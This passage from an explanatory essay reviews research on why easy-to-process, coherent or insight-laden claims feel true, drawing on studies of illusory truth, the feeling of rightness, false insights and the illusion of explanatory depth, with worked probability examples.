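People can also change how they interpret the cue without any training. Reber and Unkelbach cite studies by Skurnik and colleagues in which participants who believed that most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. The question people are answering may matter as well. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports the two effects in its title, which would be hard to explain if people always took ease as a sign of truth. These findings fit the view that people interpret ease according to what they have learned and what they are trying to decide.

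### When is an easy claim likely to be true?

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a claim is true given that it feels easy:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Suppose someone reads 200 claims, half of them true. She finds 70 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones easy to process. About 64% of the 110 easy claims are true, compared with 33% of the 90 hard ones. If she believes every easy claim and rejects every hard one, she is right about 130 of the 200, or 65%.

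Now suppose people who spread false claims polish them until 90 of the 100 feel easy. She finds 160 claims easy, and still only 70 of those are true, so the probability that an easy claim is true falls to 0.44. Among the 40 hard claims, 30 are true. If she keeps her old rule, she judges only 80 of the 200 claims correctly, or 40%, so she would do better to reverse it.

How much ease should change the odds that a claim is true depends on how often true claims feel easy compared with false ones. In the first case, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75, so finding a claim easy multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.75. After the polishing, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78, so ease lowers the odds. At a ratio of 1, ease leaves the odds unchanged.

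Reber and Unkelbach use the theorem differently. They consider only statements that a person has met before, and they assume that an earlier encounter makes true and false statements equally easy. The ratio is then 1 and cancels out, leaving

P(true | easy) = P(true)

A statement that is easy to process is more likely to be true than false if most of the statements a person encounters are true. Reber and Unkelbach argue that this justifies relying on ease, because doing so leads to more true beliefs than guessing would.

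The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it shows less than it may seem to. If true and false claims feel equally easy, ease does not help a person tell them apart, and she would be right just as often if she believed everything she heard. The table gives the probabilities for several environments, and the third row has the ratio that Reber and Unkelbach assume.

| Share of claims that are true | True claims that feel easy | False claims that feel easy | Easy claims that are true | Hard claims that are true |
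|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 88% | 96% |
| 10% | 70% | 40% | 16% | 5% |

Whether ease is informative is a separate question from whether an easy claim deserves belief. In the fourth row, ease is evidence against a claim, but an easy claim is still very likely true because nearly all claims are. In the last row, ease is evidence for a claim, but most easy claims are still false.

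One of Reber and Unkelbach's reviewers gave a more extreme example of the last kind. In it, only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true. A third of the true statements feel easy, as do one in a thousand of the false ones. A statement that feels easy then has about a one in four chance of being true, which is about 250 times the chance for a statement picked at random, but it is still probably false. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people need to judge the statements they actually meet, and that far more than one in a thousand of those are true.

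Reber and Unkelbach calculate how often people would be right. In one experiment, 71 students called repeated statements true about 60% of the time. If 90% of such statements are true, and people say "true" equally often whether a statement is true or false, they will be right in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases. Someone who always said "true" would be right 90% of the time. Laboratory experiments usually mix true and false statements evenly, which makes repetition useless as a guide. Reber and Unkelbach argue that this alone doesn't justify calling people's reliance on repetition a bias.

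### Are most of the claims people meet true?

Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how many of the statements people meet are true, but they offer indirect reasons to think that most are. Speakers usually say what they believe. A fact also has one true version but many possible false ones, so people should hear that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina more often than any particular wrong answer. They also cite a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and in a professional database, which found errors in under 2% of the information. But people who write encyclopedias try to get things right, so this is weak evidence about advertising or political argument.

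The argument from the single true version also fails when many people believe the same falsehood. Brashier and Marsh give the example of camels' humps. Most people believe the humps store water, and have presumably heard this far more often than the truth, which is that they contain fat. Brashier and Marsh also cite a finding that falsehoods are 70% more likely than truths to be retweeted. How often people encounter something can mislead them even when every report is accurate. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study of causes of death in which stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but homicide received much more news coverage. A reader who judged by how easily examples came to mind would wrongly conclude that homicide killed more people.

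The idea that people learn to use ease as a cue to truth also assumes that the two go together, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. *Truth feels easy* tested this assumption in five experiments with 712 participants. In the first, people rated true statements as easier to read than false ones. A preregistered replication with a large sample found the same difference, but only for statements that people already knew to be true or false. In later experiments, correct calculations seemed easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones, and the difference did not depend on how familiar a statement was.

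Ease of reading therefore correlated with people's beliefs rather than with the truth. Where those beliefs are correct, people could learn the association between ease and truth that Unkelbach describes. But they most need a cue when they don't know the answer, and in those cases ease of reading did not indicate whether a statement was true. These experiments did not examine whether people hear true claims more often in daily life, so repetition could still be a useful cue even if legibility is not. However, if believing a statement makes it easier to read, someone who has come to believe a falsehood through repetition will find it easy for that reason too, and may take the ease as further confirmation.

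## How does the feeling of rightness decide whether people think again?

Anyone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem could find the mistake with one addition, but most never check. The psychologist Valerie Thompson attributes this to the feeling of rightness that comes with a first answer. According to her Metacognitive Reasoning Theory, the faster an answer comes to mind, the more strongly people feel that it is right. The stronger that feeling, the less time they spend reconsidering the answer and the less likely they are to change it.

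No step in this chain requires the person to check the answer. If a wrong answer comes to mind as fast as a right one, it should feel just as right, and she should be just as willing to keep it.

### The two-response experiments

An ordinary test records only a person's final answer, so researchers can't tell whether she reconsidered. Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook (2011) therefore used the two-response procedure in *Intuition, reason, and metacognition*. For each problem, they recorded the time taken to give a quick first answer (their measure of answer fluency), a rating of how right it felt, the time spent rethinking and whether the answer changed.

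They ran four experiments, each with a different task. In the first two, 60 people judged what follows from "if ... then" statements and 48 judged a version with three terms. In the other two, 128 people solved base-rate problems and 64 judged syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In all four experiments, faster first answers felt more right. People also spent longer rethinking answers that felt less right, and changed them more often.

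A base-rate problem gives the sizes of two groups and describes one person, who might come from a room of 995 nurses and 5 surgeons but sound like a surgeon. Wang and Thompson (2019), in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, found that people answered more slowly and felt less sure when the numbers and the description pointed to different groups. People also spent longer rethinking these problems and changed more of their answers.

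*Matching bias on the selection task* (2013) reports the same pattern for 104 people who tested a rule such as "if there is an A on one side of a card, there is a 3 on the other". They saw one card at a time and decided whether to turn it over. Many people choose the cards that the rule mentions. That is right for the A but wrong for the 3, because nothing on the back of a 3 could break the rule. When people followed this shortcut, they chose faster, felt more strongly that they were right and rethought less than when they made other choices.

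Asking people to answer twice could distort the results if they stick to their first answer to look consistent. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, checked for this with a mixture of ordinary and trick trivia questions. People who answered only once were right 63.9% of the time, and people who answered twice were right 64.9% of the time on their second answer. Asking for a quick answer first therefore seems to have little effect on the final one.

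### How strong are the links?

*Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) used the same procedure in two experiments, each with 40 students and 48 syllogisms. In one syllogism, the premises were that no puppies are cobras and some snakes are cobras, and the conclusion was that some snakes are not puppies. Participants answered "yes" if the conclusion followed and "no" if it did not, and rated their first answer on a seven-point scale.

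| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rating with time to begin the first answer | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Correlation of rating with rethinking time | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Average rating when the answer later changed | 3.86 | 3.36 |
| Average rating when the answer stayed the same | 5.35 | 4.64 |
| Rethinking time when the answer changed | 20.1 s | 18.8 s |
| Rethinking time when the answer stayed the same | 11.4 s | 12.2 s |
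| Answers changed | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| First answers correct | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Second answers correct | 61.9% | 63.4% |

The correlations are averages of each person's own correlation across problems. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Speed and ratings share only about 3% of their variation, while ratings and rethinking time share 18 to 19%. The feeling of rightness therefore predicts rethinking fairly well, but speed predicts the feeling only weakly. The true link between answer fluency and the feeling may be stronger, because single response times are noisy and these also include the time people needed to read the problem. Other things also affect the feeling. In both experiments, people gave higher ratings when the premises were believable.

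The first answers were also not very fast. Participants had no deadline and took an average of 7.2 seconds to begin answering in the first experiment and 8.7 seconds in the second. Some had probably started to reason before they gave their "first" answer. Other researchers limit such reasoning by setting a deadline and making participants hold a pattern in memory while they answer.

### Does rethinking improve the answer?

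Accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, but Stewart and colleagues report no test of whether either gain was more than chance. Guessing would give 50%, so participants did not do well before or after reconsidering.

Since there were only two possible answers, every change either corrected an error or spoiled a correct answer. If c is the percentage of all answers that people corrected and s the percentage they spoiled, the first experiment gives

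c + s = 16.8

c − s = 2.2

so c = 9.5 and s = 7.3. For every four errors people corrected, they spoiled about three right answers. They left roughly three-quarters of their wrong first answers unchanged. The second experiment gives almost the same result.

These accuracy figures may also be unreliable. The paper gives an example of each kind of syllogism, but it labels the one about snakes and puppies invalid, although its conclusion follows, and labels an invalid one valid. This may be only a misprint, but if the researchers scored the answers by the same labels, the accuracy figures are wrong for half the problems, and so is the finding that correct answers felt slightly more right than incorrect ones. The results on speed, ratings and changed answers do not depend on the scoring.

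Rethinking helped more in the trivia experiments by Beucler and colleagues. Accuracy on trick questions rose from 20.4% to 35.9% in one experiment and from 13.3% to 34.4% in another. A second look is enough to spot a false detail in a familiar story, but more time may do little for someone who doesn't know how to test a syllogism.

### Does ease cause the feeling, and does the feeling cause rethinking?

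To test whether ease causes the feeling of rightness, researchers have to change the speed themselves, which delayed-solution experiments do by controlling when a proposed solution appears. In the one that Ackerman and Thompson describe, a shorter delay made people more likely to accept a solution, whether it was right or wrong. The delays differed by as little as a tenth of a second, which is too short for much checking, so participants must have been responding to the timing itself. Longer gaps may matter too. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity* (2022) describes an experiment with 676 people in which statements seemed less true to those who had to wait ten seconds between solving an anagram and reading the full statement, though sudden insight may have contributed to this effect as well as ease.

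These experiments are good evidence that speed can make a solution seem right. But participants were judging material that the experimenters supplied, which differs from deciding whether to reconsider their own answers.

Stewart and colleagues tried to change how right people's own answers felt by slowing the computer mouse on half of the problems, which added about three seconds to the first response. Participants had already thought of an answer by the time they moved the mouse. In the first experiment, their average rating of how right the answer felt was 5.12 at normal speed and 5.10 with the slow mouse. In the second, where they could not tell in advance which problems would have the slow mouse, the averages were 4.57 and 4.48. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the data make an effect larger than about a quarter of a point unlikely. The slow mouse also had no reliable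 effect on how long people spent rethinking or whether they changed their answers.

People therefore don't seem to judge an answer by how long the whole response takes. This fits Thompson's view that the feeling of rightness depends on how easily the answer comes to mind. However, the participants knew the mouse was slow, and people tend to disregard a difficulty when they can see an irrelevant cause for it. A less obvious delay might have had more effect.

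Wang and Thompson's experiments are harder to reconcile with the theory. They had 64 people judge 32 syllogisms and, after each answer, asked them a question containing a random percentage, either low (10 or 20) or high (80 or 90). Such a number works as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it. Participants then rated how right their answer felt, from 0 to 100, and said whether they wanted to try the problem again to improve their score.

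The random numbers changed the ratings but not whether people wanted another try. The time people had taken to answer predicted both. If the ratings captured the feeling of rightness, then changing that feeling was not enough to change whether people wanted to try again, and slow answers may prompt rethinking in some other way. But the random numbers may have changed only the ratings people reported, not the feeling itself. Wang and Thompson also cite a memory experiment in which random numbers did affect behaviour. People who saw high numbers were more confident that they would remember a pair of words, and they chose fewer of those pairs to study again.

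Good experimental evidence shows that speed can raise the feeling of rightness, but the evidence that the feeling itself controls rethinking is mostly correlational. The two experiments with the slow mouse give another reason to doubt that it does. The average rating was 5.11 in the first and 4.52 in the second, but participants in the second did not rethink for reliably longer or change more answers. Stewart and colleagues suggest that people compare the ease of each answer with that of other recent answers. If so, people would reconsider the answers that feel worse than usual, and making every answer feel a little worse would not make them more careful overall.

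### Why people settle for answers they doubt

A weak feeling of rightness may start people thinking again, but it doesn't explain when they stop. Ackerman and Thompson describe a second theory that addresses this, the Diminishing Criterion Model. Researchers test it by asking people to rate their confidence every few seconds while they work on a problem. Confidence tends to rise over time, and the first rating is a good predictor of how long a person will spend on the problem.

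According to the model, the level of confidence that people require before they answer also falls as time passes. If c(t) is a person's confidence after t seconds and s(t) is the standard she has set, she answers as soon as

c(t) ≥ s(t)

Suppose her standard starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point a second, while her confidence rises by half a point a second. If she starts a problem 60% confident, she answers after 20 seconds, at 70%. If she starts at 30%, she answers after 40 seconds, at 50%. If she starts at 30% and her confidence never rises, she still answers after a minute, when her standard has fallen to 30%. With a fixed standard of 90%, she would take two minutes to answer the second problem and would never answer the third.

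These numbers are invented, but people do give answers they hardly believe. Ackerman and Thompson report final confidence as low as 20%, even when participants could have answered "I don't know". Thinking for a long time is therefore not a sign that the person ended up confident, and in the example she spends the most time on the answer she trusts least.

Under this model, low confidence is also less useful as a safeguard. Someone may doubt her answer and give it anyway because she has already spent as much time on it as she is willing to.

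### The dispute over hard-to-read fonts

If ease discourages people from thinking again, making a problem harder to read might encourage them to. Adam Alter and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming intuition* (2007) by giving 40 Princeton students the three problems of Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test in either a clear font or a small, faint one. Of the students who read the clear font, 90% got at least one problem wrong, compared with 35% of those who read the faint one. The result became well known because it suggested a simple way to make people reason better.

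Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, found only limited support for the 2007 result that hard-to-read type improves reasoning. In five experiments with several kinds of reasoning problem, hard-to-read type did not affect the feeling of rightness, later confidence or accuracy. People spent longer on the hard-to-read problems but did not change their answers more often. In two further experiments with Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, hard-to-read type improved accuracy only among participants of high cognitive ability. Thompson and colleagues noted that the 2007 samples came from prestigious universities, which could explain why the original effect was so strong.

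A larger test did not support that explanation. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and others pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that difficult fonts had no effect on the number of problems people solved. They also looked for a benefit among people of high ability and found none. Difficult fonts slightly lengthened response times, which agrees with the 2013 experiments.

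The pooled result deserves much more weight than the original one, because an experiment with 40 people can easily produce a large difference by chance. It also doesn't count against Metacognitive Reasoning Theory, which is about how easily an answer comes to mind. A faint font makes the bat-and-ball problem harder to read, but once a person has read it, 10 cents probably comes to mind just as easily. Thompson and colleagues found that the speed of the first answer predicted the feeling of rightness independently of how legible the problem was.

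### Do people sense their own errors?

Wim De Neys, a psychologist in Paris, has spent years collecting evidence that people who give a fast wrong answer often sense that something is wrong, though Metacognitive Reasoning Theory might suggest that they don't. For example, people who answer 10 cents have lowered confidence, and people who fail other reasoning problems show similar doubts.

Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini, in *Feelings of error in reasoning*, measured this unease with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. They gave 145 Italian students the bat-and-ball problem, half of them in a version about a stamp and an envelope. Students who got it wrong averaged 16.5, and those who got it right averaged 8.8. Both groups scored about 2 on an easy control problem. Even students who solved the problem correctly were more uneasy about it than about the control, so some of the unease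 comes from difficulty rather than error.

In a second study, 148 students chose between 5 cents and 10 cents instead of working out an answer. The difference in unease between those who were wrong and those who were right shrank from 7.7 points to about 3. People who chose the wrong answer felt less uneasy than those who had produced it themselves, while people who chose the right answer felt more uneasy than those who had worked it out. The questionnaire may also have exaggerated the feeling, because it began by describing an unpleasant sensation of not doing the task properly and then asked participants whether they had felt it.

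The trick questions in the experiments by Beucler and colleagues came from research on the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. In the first experiment, 100 Americans each answered 20 questions, half of them distorted by a wrong name or detail. They had five seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern of four crosses. They then rated their confidence from 0 to 100% and answered again without the time limit or the memory task. The correct response to a distorted question was that nobody could answer it in that form.

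People who fell for a distorted question were on average 72.1% confident in their first answer, compared with 90.3% for correct answers to undistorted questions. They had to answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern, so they can't have found the problem by slow reasoning. Beucler and colleagues conclude that the right idea (Noah, for example) comes to mind faintly alongside the wrong one and lowers confidence. The second experiment also found this drop, with a four-second deadline and a harder pattern.

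However, most of this doubt came from answers that people went on to correct. In the first experiment, they gave a wrong answer both times on 62.9% of the distorted questions and corrected their first answer on 16.7%. Their initial confidence was far lower for the answers they later corrected, but for the errors they kept, it was only slightly lower than for correct answers to ordinary questions. That slight difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out "don't know" responses.

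This pattern fits Thompson's theory well, since people reconsidered when they felt unsure and kept their answers when they felt confident. But it contradicts the idea that the first answer to a trick question is always wrong. On 19.2% of the distorted questions, people noticed the mistake at once and stayed with that response, slightly more often than they corrected themselves. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys similarly found that people who ended with the right answer to a logical problem had often given it from the start. A strong feeling of rightness helped these people by keeping them from abandoning a correct answer.

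### How far does the feeling mislead?

In the Moses experiment, confidence was about 8 percentage points lower on the distorted (trap) questions than on the undistorted ones, while accuracy was 69 points lower. Weighting the average confidence for right and wrong first answers by how often each occurred gives about 85% for the undistorted questions. People got 89% of those right, so they were well calibrated, if slightly underconfident. For the distorted questions, the same calculation gives about 77% confidence, but people were right only 20% of the time.

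The feeling of rightness therefore carries some information about accuracy. It falls when people make a mistake, and those who feel very unsure often go back and correct themselves. But it falls much too little on problems that suggest a plausible wrong answer, and it is least useful on the most deceptive of them. Beucler and colleagues compared individual questions and found that the more tempting the wrong answer was, the more confident people were if they gave it, and the more they doubted themselves if they spotted the mistake.

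## Why can coherence and sudden insight feel right when the answer is wrong?

The speed with which an answer comes to mind only weakly predicts how right it feels, so speed can't be the only reason that wrong answers feel right. People also trust an answer because it fits with other things in their minds, or because it comes with a sudden sense of insight. Both are often signs of a correct answer, but either can accompany a wrong one.

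### Sensing that words belong together

The words milk, cloud and rabbit all suggest "white", while no single word links dream, ball and book. Psychologists call the first set a coherent triad. People can tell coherent triads from incoherent ones with better-than-chance accuracy before they can name the linking word, even with only two seconds to decide. *A fluency-affect intuition model* (Topolinski, 2009) explains this ability and reports experiments that Topolinski ran with Fritz Strack.

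On this account, reading "milk" and "cloud" faintly brings white to mind, which makes "rabbit" a little easier to read. That ease produces a brief, mild pleasure, which people rely on when asked to judge whether the words are coherent.

Each step has some support. When participants only had to check that all the words in a triad were real words, they answered 57 milliseconds faster for coherent triads. They also liked coherent triads more but did not rate them as easier to read, so they seem to notice the pleasure but not the ease that causes it. In another experiment, Topolinski and Strack played background music and told some participants that it would affect their emotional reactions to the words. These participants could no longer tell coherent triads from incoherent ones, presumably because they attributed their good feelings to the music. Participants who were told that the music would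 affect how easily they read could still tell the triads apart.

If people rely on ease and pleasure to judge coherence, increasing either should make unrelated words seem to belong together. The table shows the share of triads that participants called coherent in four of the experiments.

| What the experimenters varied | Coherent triads | Incoherent triads |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or pale print | 36% or 25% | 20% or 10% |
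| Third word or a nonword flashed beforehand for 17 milliseconds | 34% or 25% | 20% or 15% |
| Happy or sad face flashed beforehand | 30% or 21% | 21% or 15% |
| Pleasant or unpleasant words | 55% or 23% | 25% or 11% |

Dark print added about ten points to both columns, so it made people more likely to see a connection but no better at detecting a real one. Pleasant words had the largest effect. In that experiment, Topolinski and Strack told half the participants to ignore whether the words were pleasant, but the instruction made no reliable difference.

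In a further experiment, 35 people judged triads whose readability and pleasantness suggested the wrong answer. They called 34% of the incoherent triads coherent when the words were pleasant and easy to read, but only 24% of the coherent triads when the words were unpleasant and hard to read. They would have been more accurate on these triads if they had reversed their judgements.

The experiments had only 30 to 60 participants each, who had to respond within half a second of the words disappearing. In the experiment on print, they missed that deadline on 30% of trials. Ease and pleasure probably matter less when people have time to consider a claim.

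### When most considerations agree

In 2012 the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed a self-consistency model of how confident people feel when they have more time to look for reasons. In this model, a person facing a question with two possible answers thinks of a small sample of considerations, such as facts, associations and hunches. She chooses the answer that most of them favour, and she feels surer when the majority is larger. People with similar experience think of similar considerations, so most of them tend to reach the same answer.

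Suppose a person samples seven independent considerations, and each favours the common answer with probability 0.7. She chooses that answer if at least four of the seven favour it. The probability of this is

P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(7 − k), summed over k = 4, 5, 6 and 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k considerations out of seven. The sum is about 0.87, so about 87% of people will choose the common answer, whether it is right or wrong. On average they will have 5.2 of their seven considerations behind them, while people who choose the other answer will have only 4.3. Those who give the common answer should therefore be more confident.

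When asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, many people can think of more reasons to choose Sydney, which is larger and more famous. If 87% chose Sydney, the 13% who correctly chose Canberra would be less confident, on average, than the people who were wrong.

In a 2008 study of general-knowledge questions, Koriat found that participants were more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones when most people answered the question correctly, but less confident in them when most people got it wrong. In a later study of perceptual judgements, he paired participants without letting them interact and took the answer of the more confident member. These answers were more accurate than those of the pair's better member when most people were right, and less accurate when most people were wrong.

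These results suggest that confidence usually predicts accuracy because most people are right about most questions. The evidence for the sampling process is less direct, because researchers can't observe the considerations people sample. Common answers also tend to come faster, so answer fluency could produce some of the same pattern.

The calculation also assumes that the considerations are independent. If all seven came from one newspaper article, they would always agree with one another, and the person would feel completely sure every time. But she would have only one piece of evidence, and would choose the common answer 70% of the time instead of 87%.

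Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) described this mistake as part of the illusion of validity, the unwarranted confidence people feel when a prediction fits the evidence well. In one experiment, participants predicted students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests after learning that every test predicted grades equally well. They were more confident when the two tests were highly correlated, and so tended to give similar scores, than when the tests were unrelated.

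They should have been less confident. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the best prediction from both has a correlation of R with grades, where

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

If r is 0.4, two uncorrelated tests give an R of 0.57. If the tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, R is only 0.42, hardly better than one test.

### True and false insights

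When a person who has been stuck suddenly finds an answer, they may feel a rush of surprise, pleasure and certainty that psychologists call an "Aha" experience. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018), in *The Eureka Heuristic*, argue that this feeling helps people choose the right idea. They think it arises when an idea fits what the person already knows. If so, the feeling can only be as reliable as that knowledge.

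Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022) cite studies of several ordinary problem-solving tasks in which people were right more often when they reported an insight than when they reported working towards the answer with effort. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, asked 70 people to work out how 37 magic tricks were done. Some had an Aha experience about a wrong explanation, but Ahas about correct explanations were stronger and came with more pleasure and certainty.

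In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) induced false insights by having 150 students study lists of ten related words, such as flowerpot, shovel and seedling, and solve four anagrams after each list. One of the four was a lure. After the gardening words, for example, it was a scrambled version of "endanger" that looked like "gardener". Participants gave a wrong answer and had an Aha moment on 37% of the lures, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams.

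Each half of the students saw a different set of lists. One half solved only 4% of the lures correctly and had false insights on 39%. Even if every correct solution came with an Aha moment, about nine in ten of that group's Aha moments on the lures were wrong.

The students rated their false insights slightly weaker than their true ones (5.81 versus 6.12 on a ten-point scale). Individual averages typically differed by almost two points, so such a small gap would rarely help someone decide whether to trust a particular insight. The strength of the feeling was still of some use, since its correlation with accuracy was 0.42.

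A second experiment, with 150 people online, showed that the lure needed both the related words and the misleading arrangement of letters. Participants had false insights on 24% of the lures with both, and on between 7% and 12% of those with only one or neither. Related words and a familiar-looking pattern are each weak reasons to accept an answer, but together they made the wrong answer fit well enough to feel like an insight.

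Warnings give people limited protection against false insights. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023), in *The illusion of insight*, tested 255 people and found that a simple warning did not reduce false insights. Explaining exactly how the task would deceive participants did reduce them, but many still occurred. It is also hard to say who is most at risk. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking style and psychosis proneness do not predict false insights*, found no link with either trait.

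An insight may also make people less willing to accept correction. In an experiment from *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, participants compared their own solutions with the correct ones and marked themselves right or wrong. Wrong solutions that they marked as right had an average Aha rating of 3.29, compared with 2.44 for those they marked as wrong. But some participants may have had good reason to think their solution worked as well as the official one, so the insight need not have caused them to mark it as right.

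### Insight into one thing, belief in another

People can find a claim more believable when they have an Aha moment, even if the Aha gives them no reason to believe it. The magazine The Psychologist describes a 2020 experiment in which Laukkonen and others showed people 26 statements containing anagrams. Half the statements were false, including one that the Cocos Islands are part of Indonesia. Participants had 20 seconds to solve each anagram before the answer appeared. They then said whether they had had an Aha and rated how true the statement was. Although solving an anagram is no evidence that a statement is true, participants rated statements as truer when they had had an Aha, even if the statements were false.

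Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, found the same pattern for beliefs that are hard to prove, such as the belief that people's core qualities are fixed. Their first experiment and its replication had 3,000 participants. In a second experiment, with 1,564 participants, the effect appeared only when people saw the claim and had the Aha moment at the same time. The researchers think people misattribute their certainty about the anagram to the claim.

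Prior belief could explain some of the link between insight and belief, because experimenters can control who sees an anagram but not who has an Aha moment. Someone who already finds a claim plausible may guess its scrambled word more easily, but only if she can see the claim while solving the anagram. The link has held up in large samples, but it is less clear how much the insight itself increases belief.

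### The feeling of understanding

An explanation can also make everything seem to fit together. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

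People are overconfident about many things, but this illusion was much stronger for devices and natural phenomena than for facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as baking, or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons. People can work out a good deal about a device while looking at it, and may mistake this for knowledge they would have without seeing it. They may also mistake a basic understanding of a device for a more detailed one, because knowing that a lock turns because the key fits feels much like knowing what the pins inside do. And they rarely have to explain how a device works, so they seldom discover what they don't know.

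In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argued more broadly that scientists and laypeople alike treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, though a bad explanation can produce it and a good one may not. He held that an explanation is good because it is accurate, whatever feeling it produces. He attributed the sense of understanding partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it. Many explanations in the history of science satisfied people but were wrong. For centuries, for instance, astronomers explained the planets' movements by placing the earth at the centre.

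The history shows that a sense of understanding can mislead, but correct theories produce it too, so a list of failures doesn't establish how well it predicts truth (its cue validity). Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that this depends on the kind of knowledge, since people judged their knowledge of facts and procedures fairly accurately.

### Could people reason without such feelings?

Anyone who follows Trout's advice to check whether an explanation is accurate must reason further, and must accept each new step on some basis. If that basis had to be an explicit belief that the conclusion follows from the premises, the belief would become another premise. They would then need another belief, that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set of premises, and so on without end.

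In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea proposes that a simpler feeling, which he calls a feeling of reliability, plays part of this role. It concerns the step from premises to conclusion, whereas the feeling of rightness concerns an answer. He illustrates it with the philosopher Paul Boghossian's example of an anxious man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, finds himself concluding that the world contains much suffering. The first thought causes the second, but the man has no sense that the second follows from it.

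The feeling can also differ between two equally valid steps. Suppose a card with a green top always has a red bottom. If the top is green, it seems obvious that the bottom is red. If the bottom is not red, it follows just as surely that the top is not green, but most people find this step less smooth. Shea suggests that experience shapes this difference, because people come to trust a pattern of reasoning when it rarely leads to contradictions or failed expectations and when others reason the same way. Students of logic, for example, begin to hesitate over invalid steps that once seemed natural.

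Shea's proposal is still a hypothesis, extrapolated from experiments on perception, memory and confidence in conclusions. He expects the feeling to track reliability only roughly, though well enough to be useful. He argues that the feeling accompanies all conscious inference, but leaves open whether a train of thought needs it to count as an inference.

The regress argument is compatible with much of what Trout says. It implies that a person must leave some steps unchecked, but not that there is any particular step she can't check. Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add the two prices, even though she relies on a feeling that her addition is correct.

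Other people's reactions are a less dependable check. Shea thinks they may be the most important influence on the feeling of reliability, and they will usually make that feeling more accurate if most people reason well. But on questions like Koriat's, most people make the same mistake, so a person will seldom meet disagreement that might weaken her trust in a bad inference.

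## Do knowledge, ability and expertise protect against these errors?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. Psychologists had long assumed that knowing the answer would prevent the illusory truth effect, so that someone who knows the Pacific is the largest ocean would reject the claim that the Atlantic is, however often she read it. They usually study the effect with trivia that participants know little about.

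### Repeating a known falsehood

Fazio and colleagues kept the standard procedure but chose half the statements so that participants would already know the relevant facts. They treated a falsehood as known if at least 60% of an earlier group had answered correctly. They also checked each participant's own knowledge by showing the true and false versions of a statement and asking which was correct. Repetition made statements seem truer whether or not participants knew the answer. Later experiments found the same effect in children, and with facts that practically every adult should know.

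Opposing a claim does not prevent repetition from making it more believable either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports this effect among people who accept climate science. But someone can accept climate science without knowing why a particular sceptical claim is wrong, so this result concerns attitudes more than knowledge.

### Which comes first, ease or knowledge?

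Repetition could make people believe a known falsehood in two ways. They might judge it by how easy it is to process, without searching their memory for the answer. Or they might search first and rely on ease only if they fail to find the answer on that occasion. Fazio and colleagues compared these possibilities with two decision trees that differ only in the order of the steps.

In the fluency-first model, a person relies on ease with probability F, and if she does, she answers "true". Otherwise she searches her memory. With probability K she retrieves the relevant fact and answers correctly, and if she fails, she guesses "true" with probability G. In the knowledge-first model, she searches her memory before anything else, turns to ease only if the search fails, and guesses only if ease doesn't settle the matter. The probability that she accepts a false statement is

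Fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

If K is 0.6, F is 0.2 and G is 0.5, she accepts the falsehood 36% of the time in the fluency-first model and 24% of the time in the knowledge-first model. The order makes no difference for a true statement, which she rejects only if she doesn't rely on ease, doesn't retrieve the fact and guesses "false". That happens 16% of the time in both models, so only responses to false statements can show which model is right.

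The models differ most when people know the answer well. Suppose repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2 and G stays at 0.5. The table shows how often a person would accept a new falsehood and a repeated one.

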